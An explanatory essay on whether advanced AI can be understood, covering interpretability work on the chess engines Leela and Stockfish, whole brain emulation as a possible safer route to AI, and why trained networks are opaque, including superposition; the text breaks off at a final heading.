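# Whether advanced AI can be understood by the people who build and use it, and what that means for safety

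## What it means to understand a machine mind

The most capable artificial intelligence systems of the 2020s are neural networks, programs that learn their abilities from data, without anyone writing the rules they follow. People can build, sell and depend on such a system while knowing little about how it arrives at its answers. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, disagree about whether that ignorance will last and whether it is dangerous, partly because "understand" has more than one meaning. An engineer who can read every number inside a network understands something about it, as does a user who can guess its next answer, but either may lack the other's knowledge.

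### How training works

A neural network is a long calculation that turns numbers representing an input, such as a sentence or a chess position, into numbers representing an answer. The calculation runs through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer, called a neuron, multiplies its incoming numbers x by stored numbers w, adds up the results and another stored number b, and applies a simple fixed function f to the sum. Its output is a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The stored numbers, w and b, are the network's weights and stay the same from one input to the next, while the outputs, a, are its activations and are computed afresh for each input.

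Training usually starts from random weights. A program feeds the network an example and measures how far the output is from the desired one as a single number called the loss, L. For every weight, it calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, then changes the weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. The weight w becomes w − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. The program repeats this with more examples an enormous number of times. In the first and longest stage of training a language model, the desired output is just the next fragment of some existing text.

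The open-source chess engine Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a case small enough to follow. It learns by playing against itself, and no one gives it rules about things like exposed kings. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) describes its training. The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and a forecast of the result. A search program written by people uses both to decide which continuations to explore. Training then adjusts the network's weights to bring the move probabilities closer to the share of visits the search gave each move, and the forecast closer to how the game ended.

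Programmers used to write such rules by hand. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine in current competition, for a time had two ways of scoring a position. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* explains that the classical one computed the score from chess concepts that experts had crafted by hand, while the newer one was a network trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. A programmer who wondered why the classical version scored a position highly could look up the terms that made up the score. But the classical version played worse, by about 250 Elo points according to *sf wiki exploration nnue training outer flow*, a forum post that quotes the project's wiki. With a gap that size, the stronger side can expect about four fifths of the points. The developers deleted the handwritten evaluation in August 2023 because the network won more games, even though the handwritten part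 was the one they could read. The release notes for Stockfish 16.1 announced a fully neural approach.

Developers of language models have never had a readable version of the models. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) states that the company's staff design the rules of training "but not the specific behaviors that emerge".

Copying a brain may be another way, besides training on data, to make a mind without understanding it. A whole brain emulation would be a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's function by copying its structure and simulating its parts. Its makers would need to know how each part affects its neighbours, but perhaps not how the parts together produce a thought.

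### Five senses of understanding

Five things that people call understanding need separate names.

- *Access* is being able to inspect, record, copy and alter every part of a system, whether or not one knows what the parts do.
- *Understanding the mechanism* is knowing which internal parts and steps produce the system's behaviour, well enough to say what would happen if someone changed them.
- *Predicting behaviour* is being able to say in advance what the system will do, in detail or in outline.
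- *Explaining a decision* is giving the actual reasons for one output in a form a person can follow.
- *Checking a result* is establishing that an output is correct without following how the system produced it.

A system is *opaque* to a person at a given time if that person lacks one or more of these. Unlike the others, checking gives a person knowledge about an answer but not about the machine. It is on the list because it can sometimes serve the purpose for which people wanted understanding.

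### A chess engine in all five senses

The makers of the chess network Leela publish its code and weights, so anyone can inspect the whole network and switch off any number in it to see what happens. In one position, Sandmann and colleagues blocked one of the 4,096 entries through which one component passes information between squares of the board. The probability the network assigned to the winning move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%.

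Access to Leela's network did not by itself reveal how it chooses moves. Researchers had to look for the mechanism, which nobody had programmed, and they have found part of it. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that many human chess concepts can be read from the activations of AlphaZero, the DeepMind engine on which Leela is modelled, although AlphaZero was never trained on human games. In 2024 Jenner and colleagues found that Leela's network represents future moves even with the search program turned off, and that these representations affect the move it picks. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced this look-ahead as far as seven moves and found signs that the network evaluates several lines of play.

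Knowing about the look-ahead is not enough to predict what the network will play. Sandmann and colleagues read out, after each layer, the move the network would have chosen had the calculation stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the winning move ranked first after an intermediate layer but not after the last. They repeated on these puzzles the experiments that had revealed the look-ahead, and found it working normally. The late layers, however, shift the choice towards safe play, and 87.3% of these puzzles call for a sacrifice. When the researchers pushed the activations the other way, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong.

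A person who knew only about the look-ahead would have expected the network to find some simple checkmates that it misses. This is evidence against predicting the network's behavior from one part of its mechanism, but weaker evidence against predicting from mechanism in general. An account that included the late layers would have predicted better, though the researchers do not yet have a precise one. They also ran their causal tests on only one network.

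People can also predict what a system will do without knowing how it works. Stockfish's developers describe it as stronger than any human even on old hardware, and on that basis a beginner can predict the result of its next game against a world champion. Anyone with access to Stockfish can find its exact move by running a copy on the same position, but this is of limited use because it covers only the positions somebody thought to try.

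It is harder to say what counts as explaining a decision. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) showed four grandmasters positions that illustrate ideas they had extracted from AlphaZero's activations. In one, a grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provokes a pawn move that weakens Black's position, and then back to e3. After seeing the engine's calculations, the grandmaster could explain why this was clever. But a good reason for playing a move may differ from what led the network to choose it. Strictly, explaining the decision requires an account of the computation that produced it.

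The four grandmasters learned something they could use. Before studying AlphaZero's lines, they matched its choice in 0% to 38% of the puzzles, and afterwards they matched it in 42% to 58% of new puzzles. The samples were small, with twelve or sixteen puzzles per player at each stage, and one player improved by only six percentage points.

Some chess moves can be checked without understanding how the engine found them. If an engine announces mate in two, a patient beginner can confirm it by going through every reply. Leela's network also provides a check that takes little compute. In 97.0% of the puzzles where the winning move got lost, the network rated the position after that move higher than the position after the move it chose. Given enough time, the search program recovers the right answer. Quiet moves have no such short proof, so people resort to playing out games or asking another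 engine. As Schut and colleagues point out, the truth is far easier to validate in chess than at the frontiers of science or medicine, so the ease of checking chess moves is a poor guide to checking answers in those fields.

### Whose understanding, and for how long

Greif observes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that writers use "opaque" both for a property of AI systems and for the situation of the people who face them. It helps to specify which people, because they need different things. Weller (2017), in *Transparency*, distinguishes a developer, who wants to know what is working badly and why, from a user, who wants a sense of what the system might do in unforeseen circumstances or grounds to contest a decision about a loan or a prison sentence. An expert such as a regulator wants to audit the decision trail after a crash. The designer does not always understand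 the system best. Outside researchers, not Leela's developers, discovered its look-ahead, and they could do so because its weights were public. The weights of most leading commercial models are not.

Users are also easily satisfied with very little explanation. Weller recalls an experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue at a library copying machine. They succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason, and 94% of the time when they added "because I'm in a rush". Adding "because I have to make copies" instead, which explains nothing, worked 93% of the time. A company that wants customers to feel comfortable with a decision has a motive to give them similarly empty explanations.

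A second question is whether opacity is permanent. The philosopher Paul Humphreys gave the standard definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know at t all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether to trust the output. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know them all. The claim that nobody understands a model is of the first, weaker kind and applies only to a particular time. It does little to establish that nobody could understand the model, which is a claim about human nature. Humphreys accepts that a simulation's opacity would disappear if mathematicians found an exact solution to the equations that now require it.

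Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that the definition leaves unclear which elements are relevant. A scientist may well know every step of a computation divided into a few large steps, so that it is not opaque, but if the steps are single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. Beisbart proposes treating opacity as a matter of degree, measured by how difficult it is for people to know and understand why the outcomes arise. That fits Leela better, because its network became less opaque after 2024 even though nobody has followed, or needs to follow, every multiplication.

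Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, applies Humphreys opacity to language models and counts a process as opaque when the responsible decision-maker cannot survey its steps "in a timely manner". By that standard, a system's order to sell shares is opaque to the trader who had to approve it if the explanation comes a year after the sale.

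### How the five senses relate to older distinctions

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016) drew an influential distinction between transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc explanation, an account given after the fact that may not describe how it works. He describes three levels of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, and decomposable if each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a unique solution.

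Simulatability would let a person understand a model's mechanism and predict its behavior in detail, while decomposability is a step towards understanding the mechanism. No type of model automatically has either property. Lipton notes that a deep decision tree, which consists only of yes-or-no questions, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Post-hoc explanation resembles explaining a decision but meets a lower standard, since nothing guarantees that the stated reasons are the actual ones. Lipton adds that people have none of the three kinds of transparency, and that they may decide by one process and explain by another. If so, demanding a machine's actual reasons holds it to a standard that people can't meet.

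*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, by the philosopher Kathleen Creel, divides transparency differently, into knowing which algorithm a system carries out (functional transparency), how the code realises that algorithm (structural transparency), and what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data (run transparency). A person can have any of them without the others. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the detectors of a balloon-borne telescope, and studying the algorithm or the code would not reveal the corrupted data. The lost checkmates in Leela were discovered in a similar way. Researchers knew about the look-ahead and had located some of the parts that carry it out, but they still had to examine particular positions to learn that its answer can go unused.

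Creel also explains why access falls far short of understanding. Humphreys had stressed that computers work too fast for people to follow. Creel replies that a machine can keep a log for people to read afterwards, and that the real obstacles are length and complexity. On the best hardware, Stockfish can search over 500 million chess positions a second. A person who looked at one position per second, without sleeping, would need almost sixteen years to review one second of its search. They would then know every step but might have no idea how much each contributed to the result.

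Creel also points out that a machine-learning system involves at least two algorithms, the one that does the learning and the one that training produces. This bears on the claim that engineers understand AI because they invented the training method. Anyone who grasps the one-line update rule given earlier knows how Leela came to have its weights, but the rule contains nothing about looking ahead or about a late preference for safety.

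### The two questions

Of the five senses of understanding, the ones people can have of advanced AI may differ from the ones safety needs. *Seeing without knowing*, an article in the journal *New Media & Society*, criticises the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to know how it works and govern it. Access may be plentiful but do little good, and a scarcer kind of understanding may or may not be necessary.

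Lipton describes a model trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk because doctors had treated them more aggressively in the past. A hospital that used the model to decide who could wait would have withheld the treatment that had lowered these patients' risk. Tests on past records would not have exposed the fault, because the pattern was real in those records, but a doctor who could read the rule would have objected at once. Weller, by contrast, argues that if driverless cars pass safety tests like those for aircraft autopilots, and accidents prove extremely rare, it may make sense to proceed without full transparency, because fewer deaths matter more than a complete account of the software. That argument depends on people being able to count the accidents and correct the system afterwards, as they can with cars.

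## Copying a brain without understanding it

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap whose definitions the field still uses, hypothesise that copying a brain takes little understanding of how the whole works. On their account, the builders need a database of all the relevant low-level facts about a brain, plus the local rules by which it changes from one moment to the next. They need to know how a piece of cortex is organised and how it responds to signals, but not why it is organised that way. For example, if brains bind ideas together through rhythms shared by many neurons, a correct model of the neurons would produce those rhythms even if its builders didn't know about them.

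Sandberg and Bostrom also qualify the claim, saying that builders would need theories to work out which data matter and some knowledge of how whole brains behave to test the copy. The main dispute is over how much understanding this amounts to.

### What the builders would have to know

An emulation must match both a system's outputs and the way its internal state changes. Suppose a system's state x changes with its inputs I according to x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state lead to nearly the same outputs. It emulates the first if F also equals f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model that has learned from somebody's diary.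 If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

Nobody could simulate a brain for long by the strict definition, because brains are probably chaotic, and tiny initial differences would grow until the copy and the original behaved differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore settle for a copy whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a copy would show what the original person might well have done, but it wouldn't predict what they will do.

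Emulation also requires a scale below which a summary can replace the fine detail. A physicist can model the light in a laser without tracking its atoms, but there is no such shortcut for turbulence in a fluid. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if brains are like turbulence in this respect. At a workshop in 2007, most participants guessed that the right scale lies between networks of spiking neurons and models that also track the chemicals inside each part of a cell. Builders can make up for a lack of understanding by modeling the brain in more detail, as far as their microscopes and computers allow. Modeling whole brain regions would take relatively little computing but a deep understanding of what each region does, while modeling individual molecules would take hardly any theory of the brain but far more data and computing than anyone has.

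Scanning a brain finely enough to copy it destroys it. Technicians fix the dead tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. None of this requires a theory of thought, and machines are taking over the part that used to need the most human judgement. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that PATHFINDER, a tracing program from Google, reduces human proofreading about eightyfold.

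Deciding what to record takes more knowledge. Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of the receptors and ion channels that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue with an absorbent polymer until synapses, the junctions between neurons, are visible under an ordinary microscope. It also lets researchers stain particular proteins, but they have to choose which ones. If they leave out one that matters, they can't scan the brain again because the process destroys it.

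The other task is to find the rules by which neurons compute and change. The simplest model in common use, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, treats a cell as a store of charge that slowly drains. The cell's voltage V follows τ·dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R·I, where V₀ is the resting voltage, I is the current arriving from other neurons, R is the cell's resistance and τ is a constant that sets how fast the cell responds. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back. The equation is simple, but the right values for each neuron are hard to find. According to Schons, a model of a single neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of adjustable numbers or more, and detailed models often have millions. Researchers set these numbers by comparing the model with recordings from living animals, but as of the 2025 report, no method could record 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once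 with single-cell resolution.

Learning is even harder to copy. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use, and over days neurons grow new connections and prune old ones. To observe this throughout a brain, researchers would have to image the same synapses repeatedly, but the methods that can image all of them work only on dead tissue. A model without these changes might answer a question sensibly but form no lasting memory of it.

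### The worm and the fly

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* looks like the ideal test case, since it is a millimetre long and has only 300 neurons. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons reports that critics doubt larger brains can be emulated because, after four decades with the diagram, there is still no convincing digital worm.

Zanichelli and colleagues describe the main attempts. OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling. BAAIWorm, from 2024, models 136 of the worm's neurons in fine detail and steers a simulated body in a realistic zigzag. Its developers checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings, inferred the properties of the others from these, and adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled a real worm's. A model fitted this way can match the activity without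 reproducing the mechanisms behind it, which would make it a simulation by the 2008 definition.

The wiring diagram omits much of what a worm's nervous system does. In 2023 Randi and colleagues stimulated neurons in the worm's head with light and measured how signals passed between 23,433 pairs of them. The signals often differed from the diagram's predictions, because neurons also release chemicals that act away from any synapse. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation takes account of neuropeptides, a large family of these chemicals. There is also no single diagram to copy, since as many as 40% to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. The best recordings of neural activity capture about half of the neurons, and only in worms held still, because a crawling worm twists too much for software to keep track of its cells.

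The worm projects have lacked knowledge of the parts, so their failure does not refute the 2008 hypothesis. But the hypothesis has a weakness, because a defender can blame any failure on some missing detail. For a fair test, researchers would have to agree beforehand on what to measure in a worm, then measure all of it. Haspel and colleagues proposed something close to this in 2023. They wanted to stimulate the worm's neurons systematically to establish how every one responds to its inputs. If a model built from such data still did not behave like a worm, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

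Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu, who also co-wrote the 2025 report, and colleagues built a model from the wiring of an adult fly's brain, with over 127,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Every neuron followed a version of the simple equation above. The wiring determined the relative strength of each connection, and each neuron's predicted chemical transmitter determined whether it excited or inhibited its neighbours. The only number left to tune was the overall strength of a synapse. The team set it so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a neuron that extends the fly's proboscis fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model's predictions were right in 91% of 164 experimental comparisons. The model also led the team to discover that a group of taste neurons inhibits feeding.

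The model does this with only one adjustable number, which supports the idea that a lot can be done with knowledge of the parts. But its neurons do not fire until something stimulates them, and it has no learning, no direct electrical links between cells and hardly any of the slower chemical signalling that the worm work showed to be important. It was tested mainly on feeding and grooming, which biologists had already studied closely, so the team could recognise a right answer. Nobody has that knowledge for most of what a human brain does, so the qualification that Sandberg and Bostrom attached to their hypothesis matters more as brains get bigger.

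In March 2026, a company called Eon Systems attracted wide attention with a video of a virtual fly, which viral posts described as an upload of a real one. In *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company called the fly "still very much a work-in-progress" and credited existing models of the fly's brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports objections from neuroscientists, who asked how the brain model could control a body when the system seemed to have no equivalent of a spinal cord. In *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, Carboncopies also rejected the "upload" label and called for agreed definitions and tests of success.

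The missing cord is a serious gap. The Transmitter's article *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* describes a map of the fly's entire nervous system, published in *Nature* in June 2026. The map shows that local circuits throughout the body coordinate to produce behaviour, which challenges the idea that control is centralised in the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed that an emulation would need only the brain and some parts of the body, but for the fly, at least, those parts may be extensive.

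A lack of data now holds the field back more than a lack of computing power. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the summary published with the report, estimates that emulating a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's, would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and could happen within the decade. Schons, who led the report, expects it to take three to eight years. Schons's rough guess is that, if this succeeds, the first convincing mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s for $1 billion, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the dates could slip by ten years for the mouse and by 20 to 50 for the human. Even then, the first human emulation would probably be a generic brain assembled from many people's data. Copying a particular person, with their memories and personality, would be a further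 step, for which Schons gives no date.

### What complete access would reveal

The owners of a finished emulation could pause it, copy it and record every simulated neuron. They could also change one connection and run it again from the same state to see what difference the change made. Nobody can do this with a living brain. Luke Muehlhauser, a former director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that an emulation would start as a black box but would speed up neuroscience, so it need not remain one. Sandberg and Bostrom expected the same, and described an emulation as an ideal test bed for experiments.

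Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording gave a reason for doubt in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), which applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated computer chip. The chip, the MOS 6502, has 3,510 transistors and was used in early home computers. Jonas and Kording treated three video games as its behaviours. They could record every transistor at every moment, and they knew what a correct explanation would look like because engineers had designed the chip. They analysed the wiring, removed transistors one at a time to see which games still started, and checked whether each transistor's switching tracked the brightness of the picture on the screen.

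The methods produced results that would look publishable if the chip were a brain. Removing certain transistors stopped one game and left the other two running. Such transistors contribute to a basic operation, such as adding two numbers, that one game can't run without, but a careless researcher might conclude that they are specific to Donkey Kong. Some transistors seemed tuned to brightness although they had no direct role in producing it. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods found real patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information, from transistors up through adders and registers to a running program.

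Their experiment counts against the expectation that enough data will yield an explanation by itself. It does not show that the chip was impossible to understand, since its designers understood it. The two researchers also did not try every kind of experiment their access allowed. Someone who could write programs for the chip might run one that only adds and see which transistors are active. The owners of a brain emulation could similarly give it tasks that isolate one ability at a time, and repeat each experiment exactly on fresh copies. Brains may still be harder to understand than chips because no engineer divided them into parts with distinct functions.

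### How familiar an emulation would be

People might be able to predict how an emulation will behave without knowing how it works, because they have long experience of other people. 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation*, which adapts arguments from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists this experience as a reason to think emulations could be easier to interpret than other human-level AI. It adds that an emulation would be more likely to have recognisable human motives. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, notes that psychology and psychiatry already have ways to screen people for antisocial tendencies, and that nothing comparable exists for a mind designed from scratch.

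This kind of prediction is reliable only if the copy closely resembles ordinary people, and small errors in its rules for learning could undermine that resemblance. Drugs, hormones and lack of sleep alter how people learn and feel while leaving most of their wiring in place. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might likewise pass every test on its first day, then develop a personality unlike any known person's over the following months. Eth expects brains to tolerate minor mistakes because they are resilient to small disturbances. That is more plausible for a passing disturbance than for a wrong rule, whose effects accumulate each time the emulation learns something.

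Modellers may also use training to fill gaps in their data. Lappalainen and colleagues did this in 2024 for the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from microscope images and adjusted the unknown properties of the neurons until the model could detect motion. The trained model reproduced several known features of fly vision, and this depended heavily on having the correct wiring. But training finds values that let the model perform the task, and in a larger brain those may not be the values the animal has. The more an emulation of a human brain relies on training, the less reason there is to expect it to have human motives.

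An emulation's circumstances would also be strange. It might meet copies of itself, lose contact with everyone it knew or run much faster than the people around it. 80,000 Hours doubts that human motives would survive unchanged in an alien digital environment, and notes that humans can be selfish and cruel to begin with. An emulation might also modify its own mind. Eth thinks emulations would avoid changes that would turn them into agents they did not want to be. But to foresee the effects of each change, they would need to understand how their minds work, which their builders had not needed to understand to create them. If the first emulation is a composite of many people, as Schons expects, it will have no friends or relatives who could notice that it was no longer itself.

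### Whether emulation is the safer route

Eth compares emulation with two other routes to human-level AI: de novo AI, which people build from the ground up, and neuromorphic AI, which borrows mechanisms from brains without copying any particular brain. According to Eth, Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that the neuromorphic route is the least safe. It would be messier than de novo AI, and so harder to align with chosen values, and it would lack the compassion and other safeguards of a copied person. Eth draws the comparison as a J-shaped curve. As a design becomes more like a human brain, its expected safety first falls because the design gets messier, then rises above its starting point once the copy is close enough to carry human values.

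That ranking assumes that de novo AI is fairly well understood. Eth describes it as the work of programmers who devise the algorithms that produce intelligence, but today's leading systems acquired theirs through training. If de novo AI is already hard to understand, borrowing from brains adds less danger than Bostrom supposed. Neuromorphic AI could still rank last, because copying how a brain learns does not give the AI the brain's compassion.

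Bostrom had a reason not to want emulation first, even if it is safer in itself, which was that it would add a dangerous transition without avoiding the one to de novo AI. De novo AI would eventually be more powerful because it isn't constrained by a brain's architecture, so the world would still have to go through that transition. Eth replies that the transition to de novo AI would be less dangerous if emulated people managed it. Society could choose unusually intelligent and ethical people to copy, and the copies could think faster than any biological human. If they could not build de novo AI safely, ordinary humans would be even less likely to succeed.

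The reply depends on who gets copied and how fast the copies run. Eth concedes that in an economy of emulated workers, like the one Robin Hanson imagines in *The Age of Em*, the market would select for profitable workers over ethical ones, and firms in close competition might treat precautions as a luxury. Eth also cites Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times faster than people. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University ran the nearest thing so far to a human-scale brain model on 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), at 1/120 of the speed of a brain. They used simplified neurons and guessed most of the wiring from a brain scan. Reaching Hanson's figure would take a machine 120,000 times faster.

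Another objection is that the research might be dangerous even if a finished emulation would be safe. Long before anyone can copy a whole brain, scientists will be able to model pieces of one. An accurate account of how the cortex learns would be useful to AI developers immediately, whereas decent behaviour may depend on many pieces at once, including the hardest ones, which would be modelled last. A project that stalled most of the way through would then have advanced neuromorphic AI without producing an emulation. Secrecy is unlikely to prevent this, because the work needs many specialists and many years.

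How much would leak depends on whether Sandberg and Bostrom are right that copying a brain takes little understanding. If they are, the bottlenecks are microscopes and computers, and the research yields few ideas that an AI developer could use. Wiring maps look fairly harmless on this view, since they do not reveal how synapses change. If copying takes a lot of understanding, much more could leak. The work on the worm and the fly suggests that it takes a fair amount, and so does the strategy that Zanichelli and colleagues recommend. They propose working out in small animals how a neuron's structure determines its function, then applying the result to larger brains, and others could reuse a general rule of that kind.

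Eth hoped to avoid the problem by promoting tools that help emulation more than they help neuromorphic AI, especially nanoscale probes that could record inside a living brain. But Eth acknowledges that the probes would also advance the neuroscience that neuromorphic AI needs. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. A better reply to the worry about leaks is that AI has been advancing quickly with little help from brain research, so a leak might speed it up only slightly.

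But rapid progress in AI also weakens the case for emulation as a safety measure. Schons took up the subject mainly in the hope of reducing the risks of advanced AI, but is now less certain that emulation will help because AI is developing so fast. If human-level AI comes in the next decade or two, a human emulation in the late 2040s would be too late to guide its arrival. It would also be expensive. Schons estimates that a human-scale model with the simplest possible neurons would need about 20,000 GPUs. At a rental price of $2 an hour each, running it would cost $40,000 an hour, which is hard to justify for work that another AI or a living person could do. Researchers can also already learn about human values by interviewing living people.

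Defenders can answer that the timetable is not fixed. AI might speed up the research, although Schons expects only a limited gain because much of the work is handling tissue, which can go no faster than the chemistry allows. An international halt to AI development could also give emulation time to catch up. But people might entrust some decisions only to a particular person whose judgement they knew, and a generic brain would not meet that need. The halt would then have to last until someone could copy an individual and check that the copy stayed true to the original as it learned.

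## Why trained systems come out opaque, and whether another design would avoid it

Alan Turing expected people to build thinking machines without knowing how they work. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, which introduced the test now named after him, Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write a program that could pass it. He proposed instead writing a much simpler program that could learn, then teaching it like a child. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer tries to keep a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment.

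Modern training follows Turing's plan fairly closely, and developers understand about as little of what happens inside their systems as he predicted. This has several causes, and a different design might remove one but leave the rest.

### Four sources of opacity

Training is a search that responds only to results. Turing described learning as a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher, and thought there were probably very many satisfactory solutions. The procedure that lowers a network's loss does not favour solutions that people could follow. Programs that evolve by mutation and selection have the same problem. Melanie Mitchell, quoted in MIRI's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, observed that such programs are often very long, with many irrelevant pieces attached to the core that performs the task.

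Training by blind search also teaches a model things that nobody asked for. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from an interpretability company, gives the example of a language model trained on texts in which it does basic maths while talking like a pirate. The model gets better at maths, but it also learns to talk like a pirate all the time, and to use more encouraging language and more transitional phrases that begin with "So".

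Size is a separate obstacle. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights. A thousand people, each explaining one weight a minute for forty hours a week, would need about 1,400 years to explain them all. But machines can do some of this work, so size may matter less as AI improves.

Trained networks are hard to understand partly because the world they model is complicated. A program that predicts text well has to hold, in some form, facts about penguins, tax law and table manners, along with the exceptions. This would be a vast amount of information even if it were well organised. A designer can't remove this source of opacity without removing some of the system's abilities.

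The last of the four sources of opacity is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the text being in French.

### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a network has only two neurons to record three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it mentions a dog and whether it contains a date. The neurons' activations are two numbers, which we can plot as a point on a page. The network gives each feature its own direction on the page, represented by the arrows w₁, w₂ and w₃, each one unit long and at 120 degrees to the other two. If the features have strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, the activations are h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃.

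To read the French feature back, the next layer measures how far h extends along w₁. The dot product of any two of these arrows is cos 120° = −½, so the reading is f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃. The other two readings follow the same pattern. Many networks replace negative numbers with zero, which removes some of the interference here.

| Features present, each at strength 1 | Readings for French, dog, date | After the cut-off |
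|---|---|---|
| French | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French and dog | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey, uses this arrangement to show how sharing makes features harder to read. When only one feature is present, the network reads all three correctly. When two equally strong features are present, it reads each at half its true strength, and if the dog feature were only half as strong as the French one, the network would read it as absent. When all three are present and equally strong, the arrows cancel out, and no method of reading could distinguish the text from one with none of the features.

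The arrangement works well if the features are rare. If each one appears in 1% of texts, independently of the others, then 99% of the texts with any of them have exactly one.

This arrangement makes the network hard to understand by reading one neuron at a time. If w₁ points along the first neuron, that neuron's activation is f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃, and the second neuron's is about 0.87(f₂ − f₃). The first neuron goes up for French and down for both dogs and dates. An activation of −0.5 could mean a dog or a date, and an activation of zero could mean that the text has none of the three features or all of them. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic. The features in this network are orderly, but they lie along directions that don't match the neurons, and in a real network nobody knows those directions in advance.

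Networks learn such arrangements in training, without anyone designing them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2022) describes tiny networks trained to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

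A smaller case shows why training favours sharing. Suppose a network has one neuron for two features, each of which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. If the network stores only one feature, its expected squared error is p. If it stores them in opposite directions, it makes a mistake only when both are present, and the expected error is 2p². Sharing is better whenever p is below one half, and when p is 1% the error is fifty times smaller. But sharing also makes the features harder for an outsider to find. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best purely linear readout, which has no cut-off, recovers only half of each feature's variation, however rare the features are. A researcher who relied on such a readout might conclude that the network had barely stored them.

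Superposition may be part of why large models work so well. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, point out that language models must represent more than fifty thousand tokens (word fragments) with at most a few thousand numbers. In their toy model, when all the features share space, the loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, because the overlaps between directions shrink as the space grows. Four families of open language models fitted the same pattern. If this explanation is right, a design that forbids superposition gives up some performance. But as Shi and colleagues note, the test on language models treated each token as one feature and measured only the output layer, so it is weak evidence about the middle layers.

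Neurons can be polysemantic for reasons other than superposition. If a network stores two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to two neurons, each neuron will respond to both features, although the features don't overlap. Polysemantic neurons also appear in networks with capacity to spare. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real model, so removing superposition might leave many neurons hard to read.

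### Whether logic is easier to read

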